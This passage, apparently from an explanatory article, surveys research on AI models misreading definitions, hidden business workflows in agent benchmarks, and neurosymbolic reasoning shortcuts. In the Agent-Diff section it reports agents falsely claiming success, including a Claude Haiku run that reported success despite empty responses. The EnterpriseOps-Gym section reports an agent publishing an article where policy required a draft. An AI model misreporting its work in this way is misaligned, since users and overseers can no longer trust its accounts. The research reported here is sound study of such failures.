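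A model reviewed the 157 remaining errors and attributed 53 to the usual meaning prevailing over the definition, which would make them overridden definitions. It attributed 39 to defects in the questions, 35 to missing relations and 15 to insufficient definitions. Nobody has confirmed these labels, and Wu and Xiao call the analysis inconclusive. But some contract definitions are incomplete on their own. In one case, the answer depended on a redacted exhibit, so no reading of the definition could have settled it.

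Results were much better on a separate set of 671 contract questions that the researchers built around the definitions themselves, where accuracy rose from 77.2 to 98.2 per cent with the original wording. A contract definition therefore seems to help more when it contains everything needed to answer the question.

These results suggest a simple addition to a retrieval system, which is to detect the defined terms in the retrieved passages and attach their definitions. On 1,200 contract questions, this raised accuracy from 82.1 per cent with retrieval alone to 88.2 per cent. Attaching a general glossary of up to 30 entries achieved 87.6 per cent but required more text. (Other researchers have tested the effect of putting a whole ontology in the prompt.)

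By contrast, a technique called contrastive decoding lowered the accuracy of the small open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by 2.8 percentage points when the model had only the retrieved passages to work from. The technique pushes a model to rely more on its input and less on what it learned in training, which is of little use when the input doesn't contain the definition.

### Doubtful answer keys

The study's main weakness is that language models wrote most of the questions and their answer keys. Two other models checked 20 questions from each set against the sources. Both models supported the answer key on 18 of the invented-vocabulary questions, 13 of the contract questions, 5 of the exchange questions and 3 of the Reddit questions.

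One of the researchers reviewed 27 of these 80 questions. The source supported the stored answer for 10 of them, 14 were invalid or lacked enough support in the source, and 3 were borderline. One question offered only the letters A to D as its options, and another treated a permission in the contract as a requirement. The checking models had disagreed on 17 of the 27, so the review does not establish how common such defects are in the full set. Removing the 14 bad questions barely changed how well the scores ranked errors, but most of the stored answers remain unreviewed.

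The invented-vocabulary results are therefore the most reliable, followed by the contract results. The high Reddit and exchange scores with original definitions mainly show that the models could reproduce answers that the question writers had drawn from the same text.

The study also does not show what an agent would do if it could search the contract or ask a colleague. It might routinely look up every capitalised term and so avoid most of these errors. But if it searched only when unsure, the confidence results suggest that it would often not search.

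The study also doesn't show how often the problem comes up in ordinary work, because Wu and Xiao wrote their own questions to fall near the edges of definitions, where errors are most likely. On an existing test of finding clauses in contracts, adding definitions changed the score by at most 0.3 points. On another, which asks whether statements follow from a contract, the largest gain was 1.1 points.

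For a company that wants to test its own terms, Wu and Xiao offer a way to find the risky questions cheaply. A small open model reads each question without the definition, and the test records how much probability it gives to the correct option. The risk score is:

R = 1 − p(correct option)

In the contract set, GPT-5.6-terra's error rate was 1.0 per cent in the lowest of five risk bands and 52.3 per cent in the highest. The top two bands held 23 per cent of the questions but an estimated 66 per cent of the errors. The method needs the correct answers in advance, so it can help a company choose which test questions to review first but cannot flag a live request. It also works when words have their usual meanings, so a high score may indicate only that a question is hard.

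### Definitions that models see and do not follow

Supplying a definition helps only if the model uses it. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One winning entry, Redefine, has 1,244 items that give a familiar symbol or word a new meaning and then ask a simple question. One item redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The right answer is 4, and the alternative is 3. In a sample of items, human reviewers agreed with every intended answer.

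In every series of models tested, the largest model did worse than the smallest. In more than half of the series, the largest model scored no better than guessing. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the usual meanings more firmly, which made those meanings harder to override. Most of these models had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) reports a similar pattern in programming. When a line of Python code swapped the names of two built-in functions, models tended to continue with the usual names, which were now wrong, and larger models did worse.

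Some current models almost always follow the stated meaning on the Redefine items. In Wu and Xiao's tests, GPT-5.6-terra did so 95.0 per cent of the time and GPT-6-astra 99.8 per cent. When the researchers removed the redefinitions, both models chose the usual meaning about 98 per cent of the time, so the definitions clearly changed their answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, however, followed the stated meaning on only 63.0 per cent of the items, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

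Yet the same DeepSeek model answered 93.2 per cent of the Reddit questions correctly when it had the original glossary entry. This may be because models follow a plausible local meaning, such as a gaming term, more readily than the claim that π is 462. If so, Redefine may overstate how often a model would disregard an ordinary company definition. A company still cannot assume that a model will follow one kind of definition because it follows another.

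Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, extended Redefine to 15 constants and a range of units of measurement, and tested 19 models. They counted an answer as "anchored" if the model had answered correctly before the redefinition and gave the same answer after it. In the hardest test of constants, they swapped one constant for another of a very different size and asked questions that required several steps of reasoning. With free-form answers, Meta's Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave 3 anchored answers out of 15, the 70-billion version 5, and the 405-billion version 8. With multiple-choice answers, the numbers were 3, 11 and 14. Stringli and colleagues conclude that larger models hold on to prior knowledge more strongly and are also more inclined to give a wrong answer than to abstain.

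The evidence that model size matters is weaker than it appears from these numbers. A model can give an anchored answer only to a question it could already answer correctly, so a small model that cannot do the calculation looks less anchored than it is. The largest Llama also gave no anchored answers on the simplest questions when constants were redefined as unrealistic values, such as −10 for π.

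Some of the hard questions also have disputable answers. One redefines π as Planck's constant, which is tiny, and asks for the Earth's surface area. The intended answer uses the new value, but redefining a symbol does not change the size of the Earth, so a model that gives the real area has arguably understood the question better. Contract definitions do not have this problem, because the definition of "Trademarks" determines what the distributor has to report.

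Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, looked for the same failure in digital logic, where engineers often redefine a symbol for a single problem. They call it semantic override. In one of their questions, AB means "A or B", although it normally means "A and B", and the model has to simplify AB + A′B, where + means "or" and A′ means "not A". With the local definition:

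AB + A′B = (A + B) + (A′ + B) = 1

The expression is always true, because either A or not-A must hold. Under the usual meaning it simplifies to B, which is the answer ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro gave. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the local definition here, but it used the standard NAND rule when another question defined a NAND gate as one that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate behaves.

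The test has only 30 questions. Claude and ChatGPT each got 3 wrong (a score of 90 per cent), and Gemini got 6 wrong (80 per cent). Thota and colleagues call semantic override the most common failure, but their percentages correspond to just one such error each for Claude and ChatGPT and two for Gemini. Their table of error types is also incomplete, since the percentages add up to 33.3 for Claude and 66.6 for ChatGPT instead of 100.

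A separate list of failures may account for some of the missing errors. It includes two questions about flip-flops, circuits that store a single bit, which all three models failed because they assumed a convention that the questions had not specified. In these cases, the models had no definition to override. The test shows that semantic override still occurs in recent models, but it is too small to show how often.

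A model can follow a definition at first and then stop following it later in the prompt. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one common word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then complete a sentence like "The cat chased the tiny gray…". Across 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word ("letter") from 0 to 59 per cent and lowered that of the natural word ("mouse") from 18 to 2 per cent.

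The researchers then added a sentence between the instruction and the question. An ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" made "mouse" the more probable completion again. A sentence that followed the instruction, such as "The letter eats crumbs", had almost no effect. When the instruction was reversed, so that "mouse" meant "letter", the ordinary mouse sentence weakened the instruction's effect but did not reverse it. Without any instruction, the added sentences had little effect. The researchers also tried four other wordings of the instruction on 56 of the pairs and found broadly the same pattern.

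An agent's prompt can have a similar layout, with a company definition at the top and emails or records below it. If the emails call lapsed accounts "active customers", the agent might follow the 90-day rule less reliably, even though it still applies. Goworek and Dubossarsky did not test this, and their evidence comes from one fairly small model with no chance to reason before answering. Their test also measures which word the model writes, whereas the instruction is about how to read a word. A person told to read "letter" as "mouse" might still write "mouse", especially after seeing someone else do so. To test the billing case, a company would have to compare the accounts the agent selects with and without the emails, keeping the 90-day definition in the prompt both times.

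## ServiceNow: agents that confuse names with records and miss hidden rules

In World of Workflows, a test environment from early 2026, agents change records in a simulated company whose software reacts to their changes. It runs on ServiceNow, which large organisations use to track faults, equipment and staff requests. Like an enterprise ontology, the environment has explicit categories such as Incident and Asset, links between records, and a fixed set of permitted actions. It also has more than 4,000 business rules, which run automatically when a record changes, and 55 active workflows, which are longer chains of automatic steps.

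Agents work through 108 tools that create, read, update or delete records. Experts wrote ten constraints that an agent should respect although the software does not enforce them. For example, a user should not have more than three active incidents at a time. The environment's designers concede that a company could build such constraints into its system, but argue that doing so is expensive and that many of the constraints are temporary or apply only in some cases.

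The 234 tasks are of four types. Constraint understanding and task completion have 50 tasks each.

| Task type | What the model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint understanding | A finished sequence of actions | Name the broken constraint and the action that broke it |
| Task completion | A request that takes about 13 actions | Carry it out without breaking a constraint |
| Audit prediction | One to five actions | Predict the resulting database changes |
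| Action prediction | A list of database changes | Reconstruct the actions that caused them |

### A fourth asset and a lost clearance

One example concerns equipment. Each asset has a required clearance level, and one of the constraints forbids transferring an asset to a user whose own level is lower. Suppose a request involves several assignments to the same user:

1. The agent assigns the user a fourth asset, and the tool responds that the assignment succeeded.
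2. The fourth asset triggers a workflow that lowers the user's clearance. The tool's response does not mention this.
3. The lower clearance triggers a further change, which takes away assets that the user may no longer hold.
4. The agent, unaware of the drop, assigns the user a restricted asset. The tool again reports success, but the agent has broken the constraint.

The agent chose the right user and the right assets throughout, but it did not know that in this company's software a fourth asset lowers a person's clearance. A better concept of "asset" or "clearance" would not have helped, because neither word implies this rule. A new employee would not have known it either. Of the three causes, a missing definition is the closest, although what the agent lacked was a rule about consequences.

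An ontology can supply such rules. Palantir's action types, for instance, list an action's side effects with the action. But an agent that reads an ontology perfectly will still make this mistake if the ontology describes how assets are assigned and leaves out the workflow that follows.

### Results with and without a change log

Models attempted the constraint-understanding and task-completion tasks under two conditions. In the first, the model saw only the tools' responses. In the second, it also saw a log of the database changes that followed each action, including those made by workflows. Each entry gives a table, a field, the old value and the new value. For one update to an incident, the log lists 88 changes in four tables. The designers removed changes to back-end tables, which can number in the hundreds for a single action.

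The results for task completion were:

| Model | Goal reached, tool responses only | Goal reached with no constraint broken, tool responses only | Goal reached, change log | Goal reached with no constraint broken, change log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

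Each of the 50 tasks is worth 2 percentage points, so GPT-5.1's 2 per cent is a single success. Combined results for the four models depend less on any single task. With tool responses only, the models reached the goal in 59 of 200 attempts, and 10 of those broke no constraint. With the change log, they reached it in 84 attempts, and 37 of those broke no constraint. The number of attempts that reached the goal but broke a constraint fell only from 49 to 47.

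The models and tasks were the same in both conditions, so missing information must have caused some of the failures. The constraint understanding results support this. When a sequence broke only one constraint, models identified the constraint and the responsible action in 70 to 80 per cent of cases with the log, but in only 10 to 20 per cent without it. They did much worse when several violations were combined. GPT-5.1 had the best result with the log, at 42 per cent across all the sequences. Length may be part of the reason, since the combined sequences averaged 109,000 tokens of input, about twice as many as the single-violation ones.

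More than half of the attempts that reached the goal with the log still broke a constraint, and the comparison does not show why. Agents see the log only after each action, so they cannot use it to foresee that a fourth asset will lower a user's clearance. They can only use it to notice the drop and respond, and the designers found that agents generally did not try to reverse violations. Agents also had instructions to report tasks that the constraints made impossible, but no model identified one correctly.

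Agents could also have found some of the information without the log. The environment has a tool for searching any table, so an agent could presumably have checked the user's clearance before assigning the restricted asset. Agents took 11 to 13 steps on average, fewer than the reference solutions, so they probably made few extra checks. As in the billing example, a rerun could separate these explanations, this time with the workflows described in the prompt.

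The tasks also make violations unusually likely. Experts designed the original action sequences to break constraints, and agents were told to follow the described order closely. The 50 tasks come from ten templates with five variations each, so one difficult template can lower a score by 10 points. The results show that hidden effects can make these agents fail, but not how often this would happen in ordinary work.

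In the audit-prediction tasks, models had to foresee the changes instead of reading them in a log. If P is the set of changes that a model predicts and T the set that occurs, the score is:

|P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|

GPT-5.1 averaged 18 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22 per cent. The scoring is strict. A model that writes "0" where the log has "False" gets no credit for that change. The models received the table structures, the tool descriptions and a few examples, but not the workflows, so they had to guess one company's private rules for much of the task.

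The designers conclude that agents need an internal model of how the system behaves, which they could learn partly by trying actions and seeing what happens. The low scores show that agents lack this knowledge, but not that experimenting is a better way to get it than reading the company's list of workflows.

### Where the 73.5 per cent comes from

The designers also attribute 73.5 per cent of errors to models confusing human-readable names with record identifiers. Every ServiceNow record has a unique code called a sys_id, and a model might enter a person's username where a tool expects the sys_id. The designers think such a model treats "User X" as text rather than as a record with its own roles and manager.

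The paper's appendix supports a much narrower claim. The 73.5 per cent figure covers only failures on one parameter, user_id, in the action-prediction tasks. For incident_id, models gave the incident's number instead of its sys_id in 91.2 per cent of failures. Neither figure covers errors in tool choice or other parameters, and neither comes from the tasks in which agents carried out requests. For those tasks, the appendix describes other common problems, such as losing track of records as workflows changed them and failing to follow a chain of effects.

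Even the narrower figures may overstate the confusion, because action prediction counts an answer as correct only if the tool and every parameter value match the original exactly. The three models named the right tool 78 to 82 per cent of the time, but got the whole action right only 18 to 28 per cent of the time. The tool for updating incidents describes its incident_id parameter as "Incident ID or sys_id", so a model that supplies the incident's number has arguably followed the description. If the tool accepts both forms, the action would update the correct record.

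A fairer scoring method would first match each answer to the record it refers to. *Semantic Network Management* (2026), which tests agents on telecommunications networks, does this with an alias table that lists each record's ID, name and full technical name, and accepts any of them as naming that record. The 73.5 per cent combines two kinds of error. Rescoring action prediction this way would separate usernames for the right employee, which are a difference in notation, from usernames for the wrong employee, which are a mismatch about identity.

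### Two incidents with the same number

An agent can also use a correctly formatted identifier and still act on the wrong record. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Its benchmark, from ServiceNow's research group, has 1,150 tasks across eight business areas and checks the final state of the databases.

In this case, Kenji Tanaka of Acme Corp had resolved incident INC0000004, a failed VPN connection, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to draft a help article and link it to the incident. Two organisations shared the system, and each had an incident with that number. The agent's search returned TechCorp's incident, which concerned general network problems, was still marked as new, and was assigned to someone else. The agent linked the article to it anyway.

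In this misexecution, the agent mistook one incident for another. It treated the matching number as proof that it had found the right incident, although the status, description and assignee all contradicted the request. Checking that the target was a real incident would not have caught the error. By contrast, software can detect a username in a sys_id field because it has the wrong form.

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) classifies the situations that cause such mistakes. Two people may share a name, a document may exist in several versions, a meeting may recur on different dates, or the same project name may appear in several systems. The paper rates editing the wrong record as a high risk and deleting or cancelling the wrong one as critical.

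One remedy, proposed in *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), is to have a separate component do the lookup instead of the model. The component finds all the records matching a name and discards those the user isn't allowed to see. If one record remains, it uses that record; if several remain, it asks the user to choose; if none remain, it stops. In the Acme case, the access rule alone might have been enough if Tanaka had no access to TechCorp's incidents. According to the paper, an identifier from the wrong system can also produce a valid query with an empty or incorrect result, so the company's data engineers should work on the mapping between systems instead of leaving it entirely to the prompt.

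### When the rules are in the prompt

World of Workflows hides its workflows, but EnterpriseOps-Gym puts its policies in the agent's instructions, and agents still miss them. In the Acme case, the user asked for a draft and the policy required one, but the agent published the article because that was the tool's default setting. In another run, an agent completed almost every step of a customer-service task but left the case marked as new, although the policy required changing a case's status to pending when linking a help article to it. The agent missed this step even though no familiar word misled it.

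In an example from human resources, the agent did misunderstand a phrase. Karen Watkins, an administrator, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to wrap up James Hill's case about access to the HR portal and to add a survey. At this company, closing the case meant deactivating its remaining tasks, marking it as complete, and approving a pending request. The agent created the survey, left the case open, and reported that Hill could fill in the survey as part of the "wrap-up process". It had read "wrap up" as something Hill would do later, not as an instruction to close the case. The prompt contained the rules for closing a case but did not connect them with the phrase "wrap up", so this failure falls somewhere between a missing definition and an overridden one.

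Malay and colleagues tested how much agents improve when they follow step-by-step plans written in advance by people familiar with the tasks. These plans raised Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 21.6 to 56.5 per cent in human resources and from 16.7 to 55.7 per cent in customer service, but only from 17.6 to 33.3 per cent in IT service management. The people writing the plans translate phrases like "wrap up" into operations, but they also remind the agent of rules and can identify the correct record, so the gains cannot be attributed to any one of these. Plans written by Sonnet 4.5 helped less in all three areas.

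Newer models do better on EnterpriseOps-Gym. In the original results from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 37.4 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), an independent version of the test published on 8 July, ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 51 per cent. Some of the difference may come from the different software around the models. Fable 5 passed 79 per cent of the individual checks, but a task counts only if the agent passes every check. Human resources and IT service management were again the hardest areas. On 2 December, the live leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, still ranked Fable 5 first with 51.1 per cent, ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash with 50.4 per cent.

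Models have also improved at simpler office work. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models released between 2023 and 2026 on tasks such as updating customer records and scheduling meetings, and found that completion rates had roughly doubled in two years. These results don't show how the newer models would handle the hidden workflows in World of Workflows, which tested task completion on four models, all from late 2025.

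### Agent-Diff: errors in everyday office software

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) gives a broader count of agents' errors. It tested nine models on 224 tasks in copies of four services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management, and Google Calendar. The test compares the database before and after each run. The agent fails if it made any change the task did not call for, even if it also did everything the user wanted.

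A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled the errors in about 4,000 runs, half of them with the service's documentation in the prompt and half without. The table shows how common each kind of error was overall and for the models with the highest score (DeepSeek V3.2) and the lowest (Llama 4 Scout). The percentages do not add up to 100 because one run can contain several kinds of error.

| Kind of error | All runs | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
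|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, such as confusing similar records | 53.6% | 32.0% | 86.5% |
| Wrong or invented parameter values | 43.3% | 24.1% | 80.9% |
| Invented facts, such as a false report of success | 36.8% | 12.3% | 61.7% |
| Stopping before the task was complete | 29.5% | 8.0% | 64.3% |
| Badly formed output or code that failed | 19.6% | 10.2% | 45.4% |
| Wrong operation chosen | 10.3% | 5.7% | 35.0% |

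These figures aren't directly comparable with the 73.5 per cent, because they are shares of runs and the World of Workflows figure is a share of failures on one parameter. Pysklo and colleagues also have no separate category for mistakes about identity. They count confusing two similar records as faulty reasoning, and would probably count using a name in place of an identifier as a parameter error, along with missing fields and wrong data types. If so, names in place of identifiers affected at most 43 per cent of runs, and probably far fewer. The labels are uncertain because Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the nine models tested.

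Agent-Diff shows that agents often look up identifiers when they need them. In 147 of the 224 tasks, the request left out identifiers that the agent had to find. Of the runs in which the agent tried to recover from a problem, 80 per cent included a search for the correct value. For eight of the nine models, runs with such a search scored about 7 to 28 points higher on average than runs without one, though easier tasks may explain part of that difference. Still, a model that writes a username when reconstructing an action from a log may well look up the correct identifier when it has a search tool.

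Documentation helped most with subjects that the models' training could not have covered. In July 2025, after most of the tested models had finished training, Box introduced a way for other software to manage "hubs", which are shared collections of content. Adding Box's documentation to the prompt raised the average score by 19.0 points on hub tasks, but by only 3.4 points on other Box tasks.

In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise a research hub. Without the documentation, it tried to use Collections, an older Box feature with a similar purpose, and reported success even though the service returned empty responses. With the documentation, it created the hub and added the right files. The failure came from a missing definition, which led the model to replace an unfamiliar category with the nearest one it knew.

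Agent-Diff cannot test for hidden workflows, because its copies of the four services leave out internal side effects such as notifications. It compares databases, so it catches an agent that deletes the wrong file, but the copies have no workflow like the one that lowers a user's clearance after a fourth asset.

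## A driving network that obeys the rules with the wrong concepts

An agent can pass a test of results, such as Agent-Diff, without applying its categories correctly. Research on neurosymbolic learning includes examples of systems that reach the right decisions using the wrong categories, some small enough to work through by hand.

In neurosymbolic learning, a neural network turns raw input, such as a camera image, into named concepts, and hand-written logical rules turn those concepts into a decision. A driving system might have network outputs named "red light", "green light" and "pedestrian", and a rule that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The rules resemble a small ontology, and the network's learned concept for each output is whatever makes that output respond.

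Training examples usually contain only the input and the correct decision, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. Designers have relied on the rules to make the network's concepts match their names. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses why this often fails. The network can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it makes correct decisions in training even though its concepts do not match their names.

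DeepProbLog, one of the systems they tested, calculates the probability of a decision y for an input x by summing over every combination of concepts c:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c) P(c | x)

The network supplies P(c | x). The rules supply P(y | c), which is zero for any decision they forbid. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the subject, give the example of a network that assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. If the network treats the two as independent, the probability of "stop" is:

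1 − (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.2) = 0.92

Swapping the two numbers still gives 0.92. Training only raises the probability of the correct decision, so it does not favour the right assignment over the swapped one.

### Learning digits from their sums

In one of the 2023 experiments, networks had to read handwritten digits but received only the sums of pairs. The training set contained three kinds of pair: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Let a, b, c and d be the numbers that a network assigns to images of 0, 1, 2 and 3. To get every sum right, it needs:

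a + b = 1

a + c = 2

b + d = 4

Since no digit is negative, a must be 0 or 1, and each choice determines the other three numbers.

| Image | Intended reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |

The shortcut misreads every digit but still gets every sum right. An extra example would rule it out only if the shortcut and the correct reading give different sums for it. The pair 0 and 3, with the sum 3, would rule it out because the shortcut reads that pair as 1 + 4 = 5. Adding 2 and 3, with the sum 5, would not help, since the shortcut also reads that pair as 1 + 4 and so gets the correct sum.

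A network trained with the semantic loss, a penalty for breaking the rules, reached an F1 score of 99.5 out of 100 on the sums and 0.0 on the digits. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks also scored 0.0 on the digits but only about 68 on the sums, so they had not fully learned even the shortcut.

A second task on the same images can also remove the ambiguity. The products of the three pairs are 0, 0 and 3, but the shortcut gives 1 × 1 = 1 for the second pair. Products alone are not enough, because 0 times anything is 0, so the image of 2 could stand for any digit. When trained only on products, two of the three systems never classified a 2 correctly. When trained on both sums and products, all three scored between 98.3 and 99.8 on the digits.

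### Pedestrians and red lights

The driving experiment used BDD-OIA, a public collection of real dashcam frames, with about 16,000 for training and 4,500 for testing. The network had to recognise 21 concepts, such as a green light, a person or a solid line on the left. Rules then determined which of four actions were allowed: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog because it guarantees that its decisions follow the rules, given the concepts the network predicts.

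The table shows average F1 scores on the test frames. The entropy term, added during training, encourages the network to use all concept values about equally often.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Correct actions and entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Correct actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Correct actions, concept labels and entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |

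The version with the second-lowest concept score made the best decisions. With labels, the concept score rose by 21 points, but the decisions became slightly worse. Anyone choosing among these versions by decisions alone would reject the labels.

Shortcuts did not necessarily cause all the errors behind the concept score of 39.4. A network trained on the concept labels alone reached only 60.3, so about 60 may be close to the most this network could learn from these images and labels. Some of the labels were also poor. In many frames, the annotators had marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent. The gap between 39 and 60 is therefore a better estimate of how much training without concept labels lowered the score.

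The scores are averages over all 21 concepts, so they do not show how often the network confused any particular pair. But it can report a pedestrian as a red light without breaking the rules, because both imply "stop". The car would then be right to stop, but a log of its reasons would list a red light that wasn't there.

The confusion becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts under a new rule. Suppose engineers install the network in an ambulance and add a rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency. During an emergency, the camera shows a pedestrian, but the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the rules allow the ambulance to drive on. The new rule is sensible and the software has applied it correctly. A formal check could prove that the ambulance always stops when the network reports a pedestrian, but this would not protect pedestrians whom the network misclassifies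 as red lights.

Of the three causes, a missing definition comes closest to explaining this case. The rules were correct, but the network never saw an image labelled "pedestrian". Like Gruber's one-way axioms, the rules excluded some combinations of concepts and actions but did not determine what each term covers.

### Measuring the ambulance case

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) turned the 2023 paper's ambulance illustration into a test in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. Their benchmark, rsbench, contains arithmetic, logic and driving tasks that models can solve through shortcuts, and tools for generating new examples and measuring concept quality. For the ambulance test, they rendered artificial traffic scenes, trained five kinds of model under the ordinary rules, and tested them under rules that allow passing a red light in an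 emergency.

The results below are average F1 scores over ten runs, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Actions, ordinary rules | Concepts | Actions, ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept-bottleneck model | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Plain neural network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Model using CLIP | 90 | 43 | 81 |

DeepProbLog lost 18 points and Logic Tensor Networks lost 10. Both use explicit rules, so their losses fit the account of pedestrians and red lights. But neither system was run on the same test with good concepts, so it is hard to say how much of the loss came from shortcuts.

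Among the other three models, better concepts did not always go with smaller losses. The concept-bottleneck model, which learns how to combine concepts into actions and had concept labels for about 700 examples, had the best concepts but still lost 15 points. CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, had the lowest concept score and the smallest loss. Bortolotti and colleagues had to extract the concepts of the plain network and CLIP with a separate technique, which can add noise, so the two models' concepts may be better than their scores. These two models also have no explicit rules to replace, so their losses are hard to compare with those of the first two.

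rsbench also measures "collapse", the share of concept combinations that a model never uses. DeepProbLog's average was 0.86 in the artificial driving scenes, so it was using only about a seventh of the available combinations. This is cruder than a neat exchange of pedestrians and red lights, because it merges many different situations into a few. The measure would miss a neat exchange altogether, since a network that swaps two concepts still uses every combination.

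### When shortcuts arise

Marconato and colleagues derived a formula for the number of ways a network can relabel the concepts and still make every training decision correctly:

N = Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data]

Here g is the true combination of concepts in an example, α is a relabelling that turns it into the combination the network reports, and β applies the rules. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The intended reading always meets the condition, so shortcuts exist if N is greater than 1. The formula assumes that each input has one true combination of concepts and that the rules give one decision for each combination.

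N depends partly on the rules. With two yes-or-no concepts, the rule 2C₁ + C₂ gives a different result for each of the four combinations, so correct outputs require correct concepts. The rule "C₁ or C₂" gives the same result for three of the four, so a network can confuse those three and still give the correct output. N also depends on the data, as the digit pairs show, and on whatever the training objective rewards besides correct decisions.

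A network may still learn the wrong concepts from complete data. Suppose it reads three bits and must determine whether the number of ones is odd. Four combinations are odd and four are even. If the network can relabel each combination as any combination with the same parity, there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 solutions, only one of which is intended. In the 2023 experiments, every network trained this way learned a shortcut, although the data contained all eight combinations.

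The design of the network can remove this ambiguity. If each output depends on only one bit, the counting program in rsbench finds 24 solutions, because the bits can appear in six orders and in each order the network can invert none of them or any two. If the network must also keep the bits in order and read them all the same way, only the intended solution remains. None of the networks with this design learned a shortcut, and the same was true for sums of two digits when the data included every pair. Driving scenes are harder to divide this way. For the BDD-OIA rules, if the network can learn any relabelling and the data contain every combination, N has 904 digits.

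*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries, such as two concepts that can trade places without breaking a rule. Its procedure tests whether the rules permit only the intended reading, instead of counting the alternatives. Checking only for swaps would miss the digit shortcut above, which is not a swap because it reads both 0 and 2 as 1.

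A network can also satisfy a rule by never triggering its condition. For example, a network that never reports a pedestrian can never break the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop". *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of shortcut. The risk is greatest when the training examples include few correct decisions and the rules provide most of the guidance.

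### How well the remedies work

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but they take a lot of work to produce. The BDD-OIA labels cover 21 concepts in about 16,000 frames, or some 336,000 judgements. To test whether a few labels would be enough, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on sums in which both digits were even or both were odd, and labelled only the digits 4 and 9. In theory this is enough, because the training sums then determine all the other digits. For example, if the network reads 4 correctly, 4 + 6 = 10 means the other digit must be 6.

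The table gives DeepProbLog's F1 scores. With reconstruction, the network must also be able to redraw the input from its concepts, which discourages it from merging digits that look different.

| Added to training | Sums | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 |
| Entropy term | 98.1 | 0.1 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| Labels and entropy term | 91.9 | 88.0 |
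| All three | 95.4 | 96.2 |

No single addition improved digit recognition. The theory about the labels applies to a network that fits its training data perfectly, and this one did not. With labels alone, it failed to read even 4 and 9 correctly. Combining additions worked much better here, but all three together raised the digit score only to 47.2 for the network trained with the semantic loss.

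Reconstruction can stop a network from reading 0 and 2 as the same digit, but even in principle it cannot stop the network from consistently swapping them, because the network could still redraw both. In traffic scenes, reconstruction would first require separating a pedestrian from the background.

Designers can instead add rules. The 2025 overview suggests a rule that a light cannot be red and green at once. In a frame with a pedestrian and a green light, a network that reports the pedestrian as a red light would then break that rule. This works only if the training data include such frames. Designers also cannot always add a rule. For example, they cannot tighten the rule for adding two digits without changing what addition means. The overview reports no tests of added rules on its benchmark tasks. It lists four remedies tested on BDD-OIA, including concept labels, and none of them prevented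 every shortcut there.

If the ambiguity remains, the confidence scores can at least reflect it. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, pushes them towards different solutions, and averages their predictions. One network might report a pedestrian as a red light while another reports a red light as a pedestrian. Where they disagree, the average is uncertain, so an engineer knows not to trust those concepts. The networks agree on green lights, so that concept keeps a confident score.

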